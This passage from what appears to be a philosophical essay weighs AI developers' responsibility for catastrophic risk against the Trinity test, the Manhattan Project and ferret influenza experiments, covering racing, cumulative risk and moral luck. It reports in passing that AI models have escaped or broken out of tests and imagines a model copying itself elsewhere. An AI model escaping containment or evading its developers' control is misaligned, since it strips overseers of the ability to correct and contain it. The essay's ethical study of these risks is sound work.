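If the AI is a moral agent, the researcher is an indirect threatener, like the women who make and poison the arrows Andy fires. Being one step removed did not seem to protect them from liability. In one way the researcher is more closely involved, because her training methods helped to shape the AI's aims, while the women did nothing to give Andy his murderous ones. She did not intend the AI to have harmful aims, which may matter a good deal on the culpability account. But she cannot say an escape was too strange to foresee. On Burri's view, people are responsible for the dangers their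 duties of care are meant to prevent, and developers contain their models to prevent escapes.

What the AI is doing affects what a defender may do. While researchers are preparing a dangerous training run, halting their work may avert the threat. If the model is already running on the company's computers, switching it off will normally do less harm than any action against its makers. Once it has copied itself elsewhere, harming the makers would achieve nothing, and they may be best able to help. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, wrote in akrolsmir's copy that AI "doesn't have an off switch you can just flip". If he is right, the necessity condition favours stopping early, when a regulator needs only to halt a project.

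### A rival that exists

An AI researcher who says that someone else will build superintelligence has better evidence than the physicists of 1943, who feared a German bomb that was never close to completion. AI companies have real competitors, and Axios reports American fears that China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are catching up.

Even so, the existence of a rival can justify racing to prevent misuse, or to replace a careless developer with a careful one, but not racing to build something that would be equally deadly in anyone's hands. A bomb destroys whatever city its owner chooses, so it mattered a great deal whether Hitler or Roosevelt had one. If nobody can control a superintelligent system, it matters much less who builds it. In the altered Trinity case, a German test would have burned the same air and killed the same people as the American one.

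Real rivals also react to each other. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which competition is especially dangerous when rivals are closely matched, and spending on safety can increase the risk by encouraging companies to deploy immature systems sooner. On the responsibility account, this effect could defeat the justification of a researcher who joined a race to make it safer.

But one can negotiate with a real rival in peacetime. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and concluded that developers had to coordinate to slow down. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" given the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Michael Thiessen, an engineer at Google, thought China had shown that it wanted to cooperate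 on safety. Häggström adds that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be more willing than American leaders to destroy the world.

Nuclear history is a reason not to count on an international agreement to end the AI race. After the war, the United States proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear activities. Hatz cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. An agreement that locked in one country's lead in AI might fail for the same reason. A researcher does not have to guarantee that negotiations will succeed, but it is hard to defend racing as a necessary evil while opposing negotiations that could end the race.

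### What the influenza experiments add

The ferret influenza experiments resemble AI research more closely than the Trinity test does in three ways. The virologists repeatedly took a risk, promised a public benefit, and had safer alternatives.

Risks that seem acceptable one at a time can add up. Häggström warns against applying a limit like Aaronson's separately to each new model. If each release carried a 2% chance of extinction, then the chance of extinction after 35 releases would be

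1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 51%.

Kent found that physicists had made a similar mistake. They had calculated that a collider had at most two chances in 100 million of destroying the Earth in ten years, and wrote that running it for 500 million years would be safe. Over that time, their limit allowed a high probability of destruction.

In virology, past accidents give some idea of future ones, because laboratories next year will be much like laboratories this year. AI models keep becoming more capable, so 34 harmless releases are little evidence that the 35th will be harmless. Lipsitch and Inglesby broke the danger into the chance of a laboratory infection and the chance that an infection would start a pandemic. AI now has a record for the equivalent of the infection, since models have escaped from tests, but no record from which to estimate how often an escape would become a catastrophe. This supports the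 same verdict for AI researchers as for virologists under the responsibility account, because both know that their type of work can go wrong.

AI research has a stronger claim to benefit the public than gain-of-function research. Häggström accepts that a new model may be highly useful to many millions of customers. The value of enhancing H5N1 depended on what officials might do with the results in a future pandemic. This difference brings AI closer to Quong's example of careful driving. But Frowe's objection still applies, because the usefulness of today's models does not justify the extra danger of the next one, just as the polio vaccine did not justify making bird flu more transmissible.

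The argument from safer alternatives applies better to the AI industry as a whole than to a single company or employee. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wanted companies to redirect more of their effort towards safety research, much as critics of the ferret experiments wanted more work on vaccines. If Fouchier had switched to vaccines, no competitor would have gained a dangerous lead, but an AI company may fall behind if it is the only one to stop training new models. The companies would have the same safer alternative that the virologists had if they could all switch together.

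### Which scientist each AI researcher resembles

No AI researcher is in Bethe's position, because nobody has an equally good argument that superintelligence will be safe. Of the three hypothetical employees, Nadia is the one who thinks her work is safe. She is most like Fouchier if she takes precautions, answers critics and perhaps trusts her own estimates too much. If she is confident mainly because earlier models caused no disaster, she is more like the planners of Castle Bravo, who were reassured by the missing fallout of Ivy Mike. She would resemble Bedson only if she misled the people responsible for checking her work.

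Owen, who builds dangerous AI because he thinks a careless rival would be worse, resembles a physicist who joined Los Alamos in 1943. If every rival agreed to stop and he carried on, he would resemble a physicist still working there in June 1945, after the original reason for joining had disappeared. Jacob Coxon did roughly what Rotblat did when he left the Manhattan Project. The employees who signed the petition and stayed are closer to Szilard, who tried to influence the government while remaining on the project's staff. But Szilard opposed a particular attack, while many signatories want only the option of slowing down.

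Priya, who works only on safety, is most like Konopinski when he was studying ignition. His calculations did not make the atmosphere more likely to burn. But if a safety result leads a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back, the researcher who produced that result also contributes to the release.

### Whether leniency is only hindsight

Kent notes that Compton's figure of three in a million seems to have caused no controversy when it appeared in 1959. By then, the atmosphere had survived fourteen years of nuclear tests. Readers may have forgiven the gamble because it had turned out well.

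This would be an example of moral luck, which occurs when we are right to judge people partly for things they could not control. In *Moral Luck* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Nagel describes a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. He will blame himself for a death if a child runs into the road and he cannot stop, but will hardly blame himself if no child appears, although his negligence is the same. Bernard Williams, who introduced the term, used a partly fictional version of the painter Gauguin, who leaves his family for Tahiti without knowing whether he will become a great artist. Williams thought we would judge him differently depending on whether he succeeded.

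These judgments conflict with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls the Control Principle, that we should judge people only for what is under their control. Nagel saw that this attractive principle threatens to leave almost nothing to judge, because luck affects a person's character and circumstances as well as the results of their choices. He mentions a concentration camp officer who might have led a harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power.

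We can test our leniency towards the physicists by imagining a worse outcome from the same evidence. Suppose the bomb had ignited the atmosphere and the reaction had died out after a few hundred metres, but its shock and radioactivity had killed a million people. Investigators would ask why the physicists had not first measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, especially as Compton remembered agreeing with Oppenheimer that they needed more experiments. Compton's figure of three in a million would sound like an admission of guilt. Some of our leniency therefore comes from knowing that the atmosphere did not ignite.

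The imaginary director got the same good outcome as the real physicists, but on worse evidence. He thought there was a one in ten chance of igniting the atmosphere and forbade anyone to check, and few people would excuse him. Our leniency towards the physicists must therefore also reflect the care they took, and to that extent it is deserved.

Some accounts of liability openly allow a role for luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that some philosophers accept luck in what a person is responsible for, even if they reject it in other moral judgments. That fits McMahan's view of careful drivers, in which the driver whose car goes out of control is no worse a person than the others, but her car is the one that threatens someone. Nagel observes that holding people accountable for results in this way resembles strict liability, which can seem irrational as a moral position. The worry is weaker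 for defensive harm, because it does not express a judgment of the person's character, and luck may help to decide who bears a harm that someone has to bear.

Nagel also writes that some acts are "so risky, that no results can make them all right". Taking a one-in-ten risk of human extinction is a good candidate. If AI turns out well, people in 2050 may be as forgiving of today's developers as readers in 1959 were of Compton. Their forgiveness would be poor evidence that the risk was reasonable, because nobody would have been left to judge it if it had ended in extinction.

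### Too kind or too harsh

The comparison with Trinity is too favorable to AI researchers if it implies that their fears will prove as unfounded as Teller's. The physicists investigated and found strong reasons to think that the feared reaction could not sustain itself, whereas AI developers investigated and found that their models could break out of tests. Compton reportedly set a limit of three in a million on the acceptable risk. Häggström cites an interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the risk from AI at 10% to 25% in 2023, and the company has built several generations of models since then. The physicists were also trying to win a war and had no financial stake in the bomb.

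The comparison to the Manhattan Project is too harsh if it suggests that AI researchers are building a weapon to destroy cities. Critics of the nuclear analogy, whom Hatz cites, point out that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy. The bomb killed people in Hiroshima by working as intended, whereas the catastrophe that most worries AI researchers would happen because their systems did not work as intended. Their estimates of its probability may also be little better than Compton's guess. Condemning people for honestly stating high estimates would encourage others to keep quiet.

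Both complaints are fair, but they apply to different people. The charge of harshness is convincing for someone who improves a current model and has good reason to think it cannot cause a catastrophe. It is much less convincing for someone who helps build superintelligence and puts the risk of extinction at one in ten. That estimate may well be wrong, but the researcher cannot use this as an excuse without also considering that the true risk may be higher.
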